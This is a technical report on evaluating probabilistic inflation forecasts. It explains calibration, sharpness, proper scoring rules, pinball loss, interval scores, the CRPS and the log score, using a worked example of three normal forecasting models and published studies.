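# Evaluating probabilistic inflation forecasts: quantile scores, density scores and the weight given to the tails

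## What a probabilistic inflation forecast says and what can be judged about it

Inflation is the rate at which consumer prices rise. Statistical offices measure it with a price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services. Central banks and newspapers usually quote the year-on-year rate, which is the percentage change in the index since the same month a year earlier. If the index rose from 125.00 last October to 128.75 this October, inflation is 3.0%. The euro area uses the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices (HICP). The United States has two main measures, the consumer price index (CPI) and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index.

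Most published inflation forecasts are point forecasts, single numbers such as "2.5% next year". A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible rates and a probability for each part of the range. It is more useful to anyone who has to prepare for bad outcomes as well as likely ones, but it is harder to evaluate. An evaluator can subtract a point forecast from the outcome to get the error, but can't do the same with a whole distribution.

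One detail of the target to fix before any evaluation starts is the forecast horizon, the time between making the forecast and the month it concerns. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, forecast monthly year-on-year inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Longer horizons are much harder to forecast. When forecasting one month ahead, eleven of the twelve monthly price changes that make up the year-on-year rate have already happened, while at twelve months none has. A sensible forecast therefore widens as the horizon grows.

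Forecasts also differ in which inflation rate they predict. Some predict the rate in a particular month, some the average for a calendar year, and some the change in prices from one fourth quarter to the next. In the autumn of 2026, these rates differed enough to mislead a careless reader, as the euro-area figures below show.

### The predictive distribution and its quantiles

A predictive distribution, or density forecast, assigns probabilities to all possible inflation outcomes. Its cumulative form, F(y), gives the probability that inflation will be at or below y. The inverse of F gives the quantiles. For example, the 95% quantile is the value that inflation will be at or below with a probability of 95%, and the median is the 50% quantile. The tails are the outer parts of the distribution, here the quantiles at or below 10% and at or above 90%. The spread is the distribution's width, which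 can be measured by the standard deviation or the distance between two outer quantiles.

An artificial example in which the true distribution is known can illustrate these terms. Suppose that inflation comes from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Three models forecast it, each with a normal predictive distribution and a median of 2.5%, so their point forecasts are identical. Model A has the correct standard deviation of 1 point, model B's is too large at 1.5 points, and model C's is too small at 0.5 points. The 5% and 95% quantiles of a normal distribution lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median, which gives the following figures.

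| Model | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | Probability of inflation above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| B | 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| C | 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The models differ in the last column. A central bank that relied on C would treat inflation above 4% as practically impossible, while one that relied on B would expect it in about one year in six. The true frequency is one year in fifteen.

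### Where the forecasts come from

Central banks publish some probabilistic inflation forecasts. Since 1997 the Bank of England has issued fan charts, which show bands of probability widening around a central projection. The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Swiss National Bank give less explicit distributions. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) compared fan charts with dot plots, box-and-whisker plots, speedometers and plain ranges, and found that fan charts were best at conveying the expected rate and the uncertainty together. The experiments also showed that the public consistently underestimates how uncertain inflation is, as model C does.

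Surveys of professional forecasters are another source. The ECB asks its respondents for a point forecast and, separately, for the probabilities of different ranges of inflation, and it averages those probabilities into a histogram. The Philadelphia Fed does much the same in the United States, with ten ranges for core PCE inflation (which leaves out food and energy) measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. To get quantiles from a histogram, the evaluator has to assume how the probability is spread within each range, and quantiles that fall in the open-ended ranges at either end depend heavily on that assumption.

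Statistical models produce predictive distributions directly. Grob and colleagues use a no-change forecast with a normal distribution around it, autoregressions (which predict inflation from its own past), vector autoregressions (which predict several economic series jointly), a dynamic factor model and a machine-learning method called a distributional random forest.

Market prices also imply probabilities for inflation. If a contract that pays one dollar when CPI inflation exceeds 3% trades at 30 cents, the implied probability is roughly 30%, and contracts at several thresholds together imply a distribution. Options on inflation provide similar information. These probabilities are not pure forecasts, because buyers who fear high inflation will pay extra for protection against it.

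The ECB's survey shows that a central forecast can give little information about risk. In the October 2026 round, forecasters expected euro-area inflation of 3.0% for 2026, up from 2.7% in July, and 2.6% for 2027, up from 2.2% (trend.at, *EZB hebt Inflationsprognose auf 3,0 Prozent an*, 2026). In the first-quarter round, they had expected only 1.8% for 2026 (ECB, 2026). Anyone who had planned for a narrow range around 1.8% would have been badly unprepared. Inflation had meanwhile reached 3.8% in September, the highest in three years (Teraz.sk, *SPF:ECB odhaduje tento i budúci rok vyššiu infláciu, než predpokladala*, 2026). The 3.0% forecast is compatible with that figure because it is an average for the whole calendar year.

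Forecasters can also agree on the centre of the distribution and still be very unsure, as in the exaggerated case of models A, B and C. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Inflation and growth*, a Banque de France post, found that euro-area forecasters all expected inflation close to 2% in 2026, while the risks they perceived remained historically high. The point forecasts alone would not have shown this uncertainty.

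### Why one outcome settles little

Suppose that inflation comes in at 4.5%. The chance of a rate that high or higher is 2.3% under model A, 9.1% under B and about one in 30,000 under C. In this example A is the true distribution, and a rate of 4.5% or more occurs about one year in 44, so the higher probability under B does not show that B is right. None of the three models ruled the outcome out, so strictly speaking it refutes none of them, although it makes C look very doubtful.

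An evaluator who judged the three models by a single year would usually pick a wrong one. Forecasts of a single outcome can be compared by the density each gave to it, which is the height of its bell curve at that point. Model C has the highest density when inflation is between about 1.8% and 3.2%, which happens half the time. Model B has the highest when inflation is below about 1.3% or above about 3.7%, which happens 23% of the time. The correct model therefore ranks first only 27% of the time.

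The ECB's survey shows the same difficulty in practice. In July, 43% of respondents to the third-quarter round saw upside risks to their inflation forecasts for 2026 and 40% saw balanced risks (ECB, 2026). For 2027, 59% saw balanced risks. By October, the forecast for 2026 had risen by 0.3 percentage points and the forecast for 2027 by 0.4. These rises are weak evidence that the July judgement was right for 2026 or wrong for 2027, because a balanced distribution puts half its probability above the median and a single large energy shock can move the forecasts for both years at once.

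Many forecasts judged together are more informative than one, but the number needed depends on the error. The interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile should contain 90% of outcomes. If the forecasts are independent, a correct interval has only a 1.3% chance of missing four or more times out of ten. Model C's interval is so narrow that it misses about four times out of ten on average, so its fault tends to show up quickly. Model B's interval is too wide, which is harder to detect. It will probably have no misses in ten forecasts, but a correct interval also has none 35% of the time. A record with no misses becomes suspicious only after about forty forecasts, when a correct interval has just a 1.5% chance of producing one.

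Forty monthly forecasts are not independent of one another. Year-on-year rates for neighbouring months share most of their price changes, and twelve-month-ahead forecasts made in consecutive months tend to miss the same shock.

### Calibration and sharpness

A probabilistic forecast is calibrated if events occur as often as its stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability to inflation above some rate on a hundred occasions, inflation exceeds that rate on about ten of them. Model A is calibrated, and its interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile contains 90% of outcomes. Model B's interval contains nearly 99%, and model C's only 59%. Model C gives a 5% probability to inflation above 3.3%, but inflation exceeds that rate about one year in five.

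Mistakes like C's occur in practice. Grob and colleagues found that their Bayesian vector autoregressions were systematically overconfident, with marked failures in the United States during the global financial crisis and in the euro area during the post-pandemic inflation surge. Their simplest benchmarks, the no-change forecast and the autoregressions, were generally well calibrated. Formal tests of calibration examine the whole distribution rather than a single interval.

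Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distribution. It depends only on the forecast, so one can measure it before the outcome is known. Sharpness has no value by itself. Model C is the sharpest of the three, and a forecast that put all its probability on exactly 2.5% would be even sharper and almost always wrong.

Calibration alone is not enough either, because a calibrated forecast can ignore useful information. Suppose now that part of the variation in inflation is predictable. Each year a signal, perhaps energy prices, shifts the expected rate up or down from 2.5%. These shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and are independent from year to year. The remaining, unpredictable variation has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Inflation's long-run standard deviation is still 1 point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so model A, which repeats the same long-run distribution every year, is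 still calibrated. A forecaster who uses the signal is also calibrated, and far more useful. When the signal is 0.8 points above its average, this forecaster centres the distribution on 3.3% and gives a 12% probability to inflation above 4%. When it is 0.8 points below, the probability is close to zero. Model A gives 6.7% in both years. The informed forecaster's 5% to 95% interval is also narrower, at about 2.0 points wide against 3.3 for model A.

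A forecast that always repeats the long-run distribution thus passes a check of calibration but gives no warning of which years are dangerous. Grob and colleagues note that errors can also cancel over a long sample, so that a run of forecasts that were too low followed by a run that were too high can look calibrated overall. They state the forecaster's goal as the greatest possible sharpness subject to calibration. That describes the aim well, but it does not rank a slightly miscalibrated sharp forecast against a calibrated vague one. An evaluator needs a score to compare them.

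### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule takes a predictive distribution and the actual outcome and returns a number. The evaluator averages these numbers over many forecasts and compares the averages. Many rules that sound reasonable can give a better average score to a worse forecast.

A score that gives a better mark the more often the outcome falls inside the 5% to 95% interval rewards intervals that are too wide. Model B scores highest, with 99%, and a forecaster could do better still by quoting an interval from −20% to 30%. Scoring a forecast by the density it gave to the outcome gives very wide distributions a low mark, because their density is low everywhere, but it rewards distributions that are too narrow. When inflation follows A's distribution, the average density at the outcome is 0.28 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.36 for C. A forecaster who believed that A was exactly right would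 therefore expect a better average mark from submitting C, and the best mark of all from putting nearly all the probability on 2.5%.

A proper scoring rule removes this temptation because its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the distribution they believe. If S(F, y) is the penalty for forecasting F when the outcome is y, the rule is proper when, for any F and any alternative G, the average of S(F, y) over outcomes drawn from F is no larger than the average of S(G, y) over those same outcomes. It is strictly proper if only F reaches the minimum. Replacing the density in the earlier score with its logarithm gives the log score, which is strictly proper. The same idea extends to single quantiles, for which the usual score is the pinball loss, which penalizes misses above and below the quantile at different rates.

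A proper score also assesses calibration and sharpness together. Its expected value has three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for distinguishing years in which inflation is likely to be high from years in which it is not, and a remainder that depends only on how variable inflation is. Neither the forecaster who uses the signal nor the one who repeats the long-run distribution is penalized for miscalibration, but only the first receives the credit.

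The guarantee applies only to average scores, so a worse forecast can still score better on a single outcome. It also places the true distribution first but doesn't determine the order of the others. A has a better average score than both B and C under every strictly proper rule, but whether B or C comes second can depend on the rule.

In this report, lower scores are better. Some papers and software packages report the same scores with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Multiplying by minus one converts between the two.

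## Scoring one quantile at a time with the pinball loss

A forecaster who puts the 95% quantile of next year's inflation at 4.1% has made a claim that an evaluator can score without seeing the rest of the distribution. The usual score for it is the pinball loss, also known as the quantile score. For a quantile level t, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

- t(y − q) when y is at or above q,
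- (1 − t)(q − y) when y is below q.

The pinball loss is the distance between forecast and outcome multiplied by a rate that depends on whether the outcome falls above or below the forecast. At the median both rates are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error. At the 95% quantile the rate is 0.95 above the forecast and 0.05 below it, so an outcome one percentage point above the forecast gives a loss nineteen times as large as an outcome one point below it.

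Model A's 95% quantile is 4.145%. If inflation is 3%, the outcome is 1.145 points below the quantile and the loss is 0.05 × 1.145 = 0.057. If inflation is 6%, the outcome is 1.855 points above and the loss is 0.95 × 1.855 = 1.76. At the median, the losses for the same two outcomes are 0.25 and 1.75. The 6% outcome gives A almost the same loss at both levels, although the 95% quantile was much nearer to it.

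### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Suppose the forecaster raises q by a small amount. The loss grows at the rate 1 − t if the outcome lies below q, which happens with probability F(q), where F is the true distribution. It shrinks at the rate t if the outcome lies above q, which happens with probability 1 − F(q). The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − t)F(q) − t(1 − F(q))
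= F(q) − t.

The slope of the expected loss is negative when q is below the true t-quantile and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at the t-quantile, where F(q) = t. A forecaster who wants a low average loss therefore has no reason to report any other value.

The slope also determines how much a wrong quantile raises the expected loss. Model B, which is too wide, puts its 95% quantile 0.82 points too high, and model C, which is too narrow, puts it 0.82 points too low. The errors are the same size, but C's raises the expected loss more. Above 4.145%, F can only rise from 0.95 towards 1, so the slope stays small, while at C's quantile F has already dropped to 0.79 and the slope is steeper. The expected loss is 0.103 for A, 0.126 for B and 0.157 for C.

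C nevertheless has a smaller loss than A in the 81% of years when inflation is below about 3.36%, because its quantile is lower and so closer to inflation in ordinary years. C's higher average loss comes entirely from the other 19% of years, so an evaluator with only a few calm years of data will probably prefer the wrong model.

### Why raw losses cannot be compared across quantiles

Even a perfect forecast has a positive expected loss, and its size depends on the quantile level. For a normal distribution with the correct quantile, the expected loss equals the standard deviation times the height of the standard bell curve at that quantile. For model A this gives 0.103 at the 5% and 95% quantiles and 0.399 at the median. Model A is exactly right at all three, so the difference doesn't mean that it forecasts the tails four times as well as the centre. The outer quantiles have smaller losses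 because in nineteen years out of twenty the loss is only 0.05 times the distance between the outcome and the forecast.

Because of this difference, an unweighted average of the losses mostly measures accuracy at the centre of the distribution. Across the nineteen levels from 5% to 95% in five-point steps, the four in the tails (5%, 10%, 90% and 95%) account for 10% of model A's total loss, and the eleven from 25% to 75% account for 72%. Cutting the tail losses by a fifth would lower the total by only 2%, and a cut of less than 3% at the eleven middle levels would do the same.

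The score ratio at a quantile is the model's average pinball loss divided by the benchmark's at the same level, which removes the difference in scale. A ratio below 1 means the model did better. With model A as the benchmark, the expected values are as follows. Each row holds for both of its levels because the distributions are symmetric.

| Quantile level | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Expected loss, C | Ratio B/A | Ratio C/A |
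|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 0.103 | 0.126 | 0.157 | 1.22 | 1.52 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.175 | 0.203 | 0.222 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.318 | 0.334 | 0.337 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The faults of B and C do not show at the median, show slightly at the quartiles and show clearly at the outer quantiles. The raw losses of C and A differ by 0.054 at the 95% quantile, which looks small next to a loss of 0.399 at the median.

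Papers report pinball loss relative to a benchmark in several forms. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of risks to economic growth, gives the percentage reduction in loss, both for all nineteen quantile levels together and for blocks of neighbouring levels. A 5% reduction is a score ratio of 0.95. *Words Matter* (2025), which forecasts economic downside risks from company texts, reports improvement over a benchmark as a quantile skill score.

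Loss ratios can mislead in two ways. First, a weak benchmark makes every model look better. If the benchmark were model C, B's ratio at the 95% quantile would be 0.80, which looks like a 20% improvement, although B's quantile is as far from the truth as C's. Second, averaging monthly ratios gives erratic results. The benchmark's quantile sometimes lands almost exactly on the outcome, so its loss for that month is close to zero and one enormous ratio dominates the average. The evaluator should instead average each model's losses over time and then divide.

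### The interval score

Many forecasters publish an interval instead of separate quantiles. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile, l, to the 95% quantile, u. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, is the width of the interval plus a penalty for a miss. With α for the probability that the interval leaves out (0.1 here), the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

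This score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025, *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*). Model A's interval runs from 0.855% to 4.145%. When inflation is 3%, the two losses are 0.107 and 0.057, and twenty times their sum is 3.29, the width of the interval. When inflation is 6%, the losses are 0.257 and 1.762, and the score is 40.4. Of that, 3.29 is the width and 37.1 is the penalty for missing by 1.855 percentage points.

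The interval score is a sum of pinball losses, so its expected value is lowest when both ends of the interval are the true quantiles. It ranks forecasts the same way as the two losses added together, but its parts are easier to interpret. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend showing the width and the penalties for misses on each side separately, to explain why one forecast beats another. In the running example, A's expected score of 4.13 consists of 3.29 for width and 0.84 for misses. B's 5.02 is nearly all width (4.93), and C's score of about 6.3 is mostly misses (4.62).

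A model with a good lower bound and a poor upper bound can have the same sum as a model with the opposite fault, but a central bank worried about high inflation would not consider them equally good. It is better to report the losses at the 5% and 95% quantiles separately, even when the forecast came as an interval.

### Common mistakes

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. Using it as a score favours intervals that are too wide, as the −20% to 30% forecast showed. For this reason, *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, reports a version of the interval score alongside coverage.

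Rewarding coverage close to 90%, instead of high coverage, does not solve the problem. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage with worthless forecasts by quoting −20% to 30% in nine months out of ten and 29% to 30% in the tenth. The average interval score of these forecasts would be about 98, against 4.1 for model A.

Coverage can mislead in the same way even when forecasts are made in good faith. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) compares models of hourly British power prices. The benchmark's 90% intervals contained 89.3% of all prices, closer to the target than any other model's, but only 6% of prices above £200 per megawatt-hour. Low coverage of extreme outcomes does not by itself show that a forecast is poor, since even model A's interval, which is exactly right, contains only a quarter of inflation rates above 4%. The interval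 scores are better evidence against the benchmark, because a combination of two other models scored 38.1% lower. Recalibrating the intervals corrected their overall coverage but did not improve the interval score.

Counting how often outcomes pass a single quantile has the same weakness, because it ignores the size of the misses. *A Markov duration model with power-law decay via level-slope matching* (2026) tested forecasts of durations in financial markets on six samples. In all six, the share of durations above the 99% quantile was closest to the correct 1% for the new model, but a rival model had the lower pinball loss at the 90% quantile. These results do not conflict, because they concern different quantiles, but a reader who had seen only the frequencies would have expected the new model to be better throughout.

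A 95% quantile can't be lower than a 90% quantile, but models that estimate each level separately sometimes produce such a pair. The pinball loss doesn't detect this because it scores each level on its own. Suppose a model forecasts 3.6% for the 90% quantile and 3.4% for the 95% quantile. Swapping the two lowers the sum of their losses by (0.95 − 0.90) × (3.6 − 3.4) = 0.01, whatever inflation turns out to be. The same calculation works for any crossed pair, so sorting a set of quantiles never raises their total loss when the levels are weighted equally. Sorting can still raise the loss at one of the levels, and it can raise the weighted total if the evaluator gives the levels unequal weights. Evaluators who sort should do so for every model and report it.

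**Scoring a median by squared error.** Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, so it is the wrong score for a median unless the two coincide. They do in the running example, so the mistake is harmless there, but inflation risks are often lopsided. Suppose the five equally likely outcomes are 1.5%, 2%, 2.5%, 3% and 6%. The median is 2.5% and the mean is 3%. The expected squared error is 2.75 for a forecast of 2.5% and 2.50 for a forecast of 3%, so a forecaster who correctly reports the median scores worse than one who reports the mean. The expected pinball loss correctly favours the median, at 0.55 for 2.5% and 0.60 for 3%.

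The opposite mismatch, scoring a mean forecast by absolute error, does as much damage. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster always reported the true mean given everything known at the time, and another always reported 0.05. The second had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favours the median, and the median of this skewed distribution was less than half the mean. A third forecaster who reported the true median scored 0.86. Survey forecasts of inflation can have this problem because the questions don't always specify which statistic respondents should report. The Livingston survey, the oldest continuous survey of economists' expectations, asks only for a forecast.

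Squared error also depends more heavily on a few extreme outcomes than the pinball loss, which grows only in proportion to the error. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) cites this as an advantage of the pinball loss. If the median forecast is 2.5%, the loss from an outcome of 6% is 49 times the loss from an outcome of 3% under squared error, and seven times under the pinball loss.

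### Quantile regression and the other consistent scores

The pinball loss can also be used to build forecasts through quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. Ordinary regression models the mean by choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. Quantile regression instead minimises the sum of pinball losses at one level, so it models that quantile as a function of predictors such as unemployment or oil prices. Without predictors, the result is the sample quantile, which at the 95% level is a number with about 95% of past outcomes below it.

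Fitting and scoring therefore use the same formula, so the loss on the data used for fitting is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Adding a predictor can never raise that loss, even if the predictor is pure noise. The evaluator needs forecasts of outcomes that were not used in the estimation.

Gneiting calls a score consistent for a quantile if no other forecast has a lower expected score than the true quantile. The pinball loss is one of infinitely many consistent scores. Under mild conditions, each of them can be produced by applying a function g that never decreases to both the forecast and the outcome, then taking the pinball loss of the results. If g leaves the numbers unchanged, this gives the ordinary pinball loss. *QuantSightBench* uses logarithms so that questions about very large quantities do not dominate the average. Logarithms don't work for inflation, which can be zero or negative.

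The true quantile has the best expected value under every one of these scores, but they can rank two wrong quantiles differently. With g(x) = e^(x − 2.5), the penalty for a miss of a given size grows by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra point of inflation. At the 95% quantile the expected scores are then 0.35 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.54 for B, while the ordinary pinball loss puts B ahead of C. B's quantile of 4.97% lies where the new score magnifies distances most, and the magnified gap adds to B's score in nearly every year. Both rankings are valid, because the scores average over different decisions and B and C do badly in different ones.

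Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) proved in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that every consistent quantile score is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each possible threshold. For the 95% quantile, each elementary score is the penalty for an official who acts if the forecast quantile is above the threshold. The penalty is 0.05 if the official acts and inflation stays at or below the threshold, and 0.95 if the official does not act and inflation passes it. The pinball loss gives all thresholds equal weight. Model C does worse than B for thresholds between 3.32% and 4.145%, because it fails to prompt worthwhile action, and better between 4.145% and 4.97%, where B prompts action too readily. They tie outside that range. A plot of the average elementary score against the threshold, which Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram, shows where the two forecasts' curves cross. If one forecast's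 curve is lower everywhere, that forecast does better under every consistent score.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, showed that the ranking by pinball loss holds for all consistent scores if both models are correctly specified, neither has estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may change with the score. In a simulation designed to resemble daily stock returns, Patton compared a forecaster who tracked changes in the mean with one who tracked changes in volatility. At the 5% quantile, the volatility forecaster did better under every score tried. At the 25% quantile, the better forecaster depended on the score, and the ordinary pinball loss was close to the point where the ranking reversed.

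Inflation forecasts can't be assumed to meet any of the three conditions. Patton also compared one-year forecasts of US CPI inflation from 1982 to 2016, this time as forecasts of the mean. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff did best, followed by the Survey of Professional Forecasters and then the Michigan survey of households. Other scores that are equally valid for the mean reversed parts of this order. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the example is weak evidence about which forecaster was better, but it does show that rankings can depend on the score.

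Patton concludes that whoever commissions forecasts should announce the exact score in advance, not just the quantile, so that forecasters can tune their models to it. For inflation quantiles, the ordinary pinball loss is the natural choice because it is measured in percentage points and quantile regression already minimises it. When two models have similar scores, a Murphy diagram will show whether their ranking depends on the choice of score.

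## Scoring the whole distribution: the CRPS and the log score

The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time, so comparing full predictive distributions requires a score for the whole distribution. Economists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the log score. Both are strictly proper, but they measure errors differently and can rank two wrong forecasts in opposite orders.

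### The CRPS

Model A gives a probability of 0.933 to inflation at or below 4%. If inflation comes in at 6%, that event has not happened, and the squared gap between the forecast and the result is 0.933² = 0.87. If inflation comes in at 3%, the event has happened, and the squared gap is (1 − 0.933)² = 0.004. This squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for forecasts of events such as rain. The CRPS adds up the squared gaps over all thresholds x:

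CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at or below the threshold x and 0 if it is above. The documentation of scoringrules, a software library for computing these scores, uses this definition. Thresholds are in percentage points, so the CRPS is too. For a point forecast, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so evaluators can compare point and density forecasts on one scale. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) used it this way to compare professional forecasts of US inflation with no-change forecasts, both with and without a distribution around them.

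The CRPS is also twice the integral of the pinball loss over all quantile levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ PL(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

Here PL(t) is the pinball loss of the forecast's t-quantile. To see why the two formulas agree, take a threshold x below the outcome. The quantiles below x have levels from 0 to F(x), and the distance from each of them to the outcome includes a small step at x, which the pinball loss weights by t. Integrating t from 0 to F(x) gives F(x)²/2, and doubling it gives F(x)², the squared gap at x. For a threshold above the outcome, the weight is 1 − t, and the same calculation over levels from F(x) to 1 gives (1 − F(x))².

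For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with Φ and φ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

Many models produce a large sample of simulated inflation rates, or draws, instead of a formula. The CRPS of such a sample equals the average distance between the draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws.

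### What a grid of quantiles leaves out

Forecasters often publish only nineteen quantiles, from 5% to 95% in five-point steps. Twice the average pinball loss over this grid approximates the CRPS. For an outcome of 6%, this approximation gives 3.03 for model A, 2.80 for B and 3.27 for C. The exact values are 2.94, 2.66 and 3.22, which rank the models in the same order.

The grid omits everything below the 5% quantile and above the 95% quantile. Suppose model A kept its 95% quantile at 4.1% but gave no probability to inflation above 5%. This would not change its grid score, whatever inflation turned out to be. The full CRPS would barely change either, because the levels outside 5% to 95% contribute only 2% of A's expected CRPS when A is the true distribution. The grid therefore loses little of the CRPS, but neither score depends much on the far tails. An evaluator who cares about them needs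 more extreme quantiles or a score that gives the tails extra weight.

A coarser grid of quantiles is a rougher substitute for the CRPS. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) scored inflation forecasts for 2013–2023 both by the CRPS and by an average over four quantiles, at the 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% levels. The four-quantile scores were between 12% and 23% lower than the CRPS for the same forecasts, so readers can't compare the two kinds of score across papers. Using four quantiles also changed one ranking. Among forecasts made in the autumn for the following year, an autoregression with an added predictor beat a plain one on the CRPS, by 1.68 to 1.72, but lost on the four quantiles, by 1.42 to 1.40. These gaps are too small to show which model was better.

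### The log score

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, −log f(y). For a normal forecast it is

log σ + ½ log(2π) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The log score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome, so it doesn't matter whether the rest of the probability was close to the outcome or far away. Statisticians call this property locality. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) cites proofs that the log score is the only smooth, proper score for continuous outcomes that has this property, apart from rescaled versions of it.

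The difference between two forecasts' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the densities they gave the outcome. If one forecast scores 3 points better than another, it gave the outcome about twenty times the density. Some papers print a log score for which higher is better next to a CRPS for which lower is better, so readers should check the sign convention of each score.

### An outcome of 6%

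The table gives both scores for the three models, first for an ordinary outcome of 3% and then for one of 6%.

| Model | CRPS at 3% | CRPS at 6% | Log score at 3% | Log score at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (standard deviation 1) | 0.33 | 2.94 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| B (standard deviation 1.5) | 0.42 | 2.66 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| C (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.30 | 3.22 | 0.7 | 24.7 |

Both scores rank C first if inflation turns out to be 3% and last if it is 6%, but they differ in how far apart they place the models. At 6%, draws from each model lie about 3.5 points from the outcome on average, so the CRPS separates the models only through the deduction for spread, which is 0.56 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.28 for C. The log score depends on the squared distance between the outcome and the mean, measured in standard deviations. For C, that distance is 7 standard deviations, and 7²/2 = 24.5 makes up nearly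 the whole score.

One such quarter can dominate the average log score. Suppose inflation is 6% instead of 3% in one of 80 forecast quarters. Model C's average log score rises by (24.7 − 0.7)/80 = 0.30, A's by 0.075 and B's by 0.033. The average CRPS rises by 0.036 for C, 0.033 for A and 0.028 for B, so the gaps between the models hardly change.

A rise of 0.30 is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose inflation in the other 79 quarters was normally distributed with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Over those quarters the narrow model C has the better average log score, 0.95 against 1.10 for A. Adding the 6% quarter gives A the better average, 1.17 against 1.24 for C. On the CRPS, C is better by 0.025 without the 6% quarter and still better by 0.021 with it.

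Which ranking is better depends on what the 6% quarter was. If such quarters occur about once in twenty years, C is a dangerous model for a central bank and should rank lower. If the figure came from a data error or a one-off tax change that no model was meant to predict, one quarter has outweighed the other 79 in the log score. An evaluator who uses the log score should report the average with and without the worst quarter and explain what happened in it.

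### Turning quantiles into a density

The CRPS needs only quantiles, but the log score needs a density. Quantile regression and many surveys do not supply one, so someone has to construct it. The most common method in research on risks to growth and inflation is to fit a skewed t distribution, a version of Student's t distribution that can lean to one side. Its density is

f(y) = (2/σ) · t(z; ν) · T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1), with z = (y − μ)/σ,

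where t and T are the density and the cumulative distribution of Student's t. The parameter μ sets the location, σ the scale, α the lean and ν the thickness of the tails. If α is zero the distribution is an ordinary Student's t, and if ν is also infinite it is normal.

In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks* (2020), Adams, Adrian and colleagues used this method for US growth, unemployment and inflation. They first estimated how the quantiles of professional forecasters' errors varied with an index of financial conditions. For each quarter, they then chose the four parameters of the skewed t that minimised the squared distance between its 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles and the estimated ones. The resulting density is smooth, but its shape beyond the 95% quantile comes from the formula, since no quantiles were estimated there. It also has only one peak, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge as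 a limitation.

In *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024) compared this method with interpolation. They estimated nineteen quantiles, sorted any that crossed, and spread the probability evenly between each neighbouring pair. Beyond the outermost quantiles, they attached normal tails, each matching the two nearest quantiles. For model A, the 5% of probability between the 90% quantile (3.78%) and the 95% quantile (4.14%) would have a constant density of 0.05/0.363 = 0.138, while the true normal density falls from 0.176 to 0.103 over that range.

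In simulations, Mitchell and colleagues drew samples from five known distributions and measured the expected gap in log score between each constructed density and the true one. When the true distribution had one peak, interpolation and the skewed t did about equally well. With two peaks and a sample of 100, the gap was 0.03 for interpolation and 0.30 for the skewed t. Nineteen quantiles worked better than four, which were too coarse, and better than 99, which brought in noisy estimates from the far tails.

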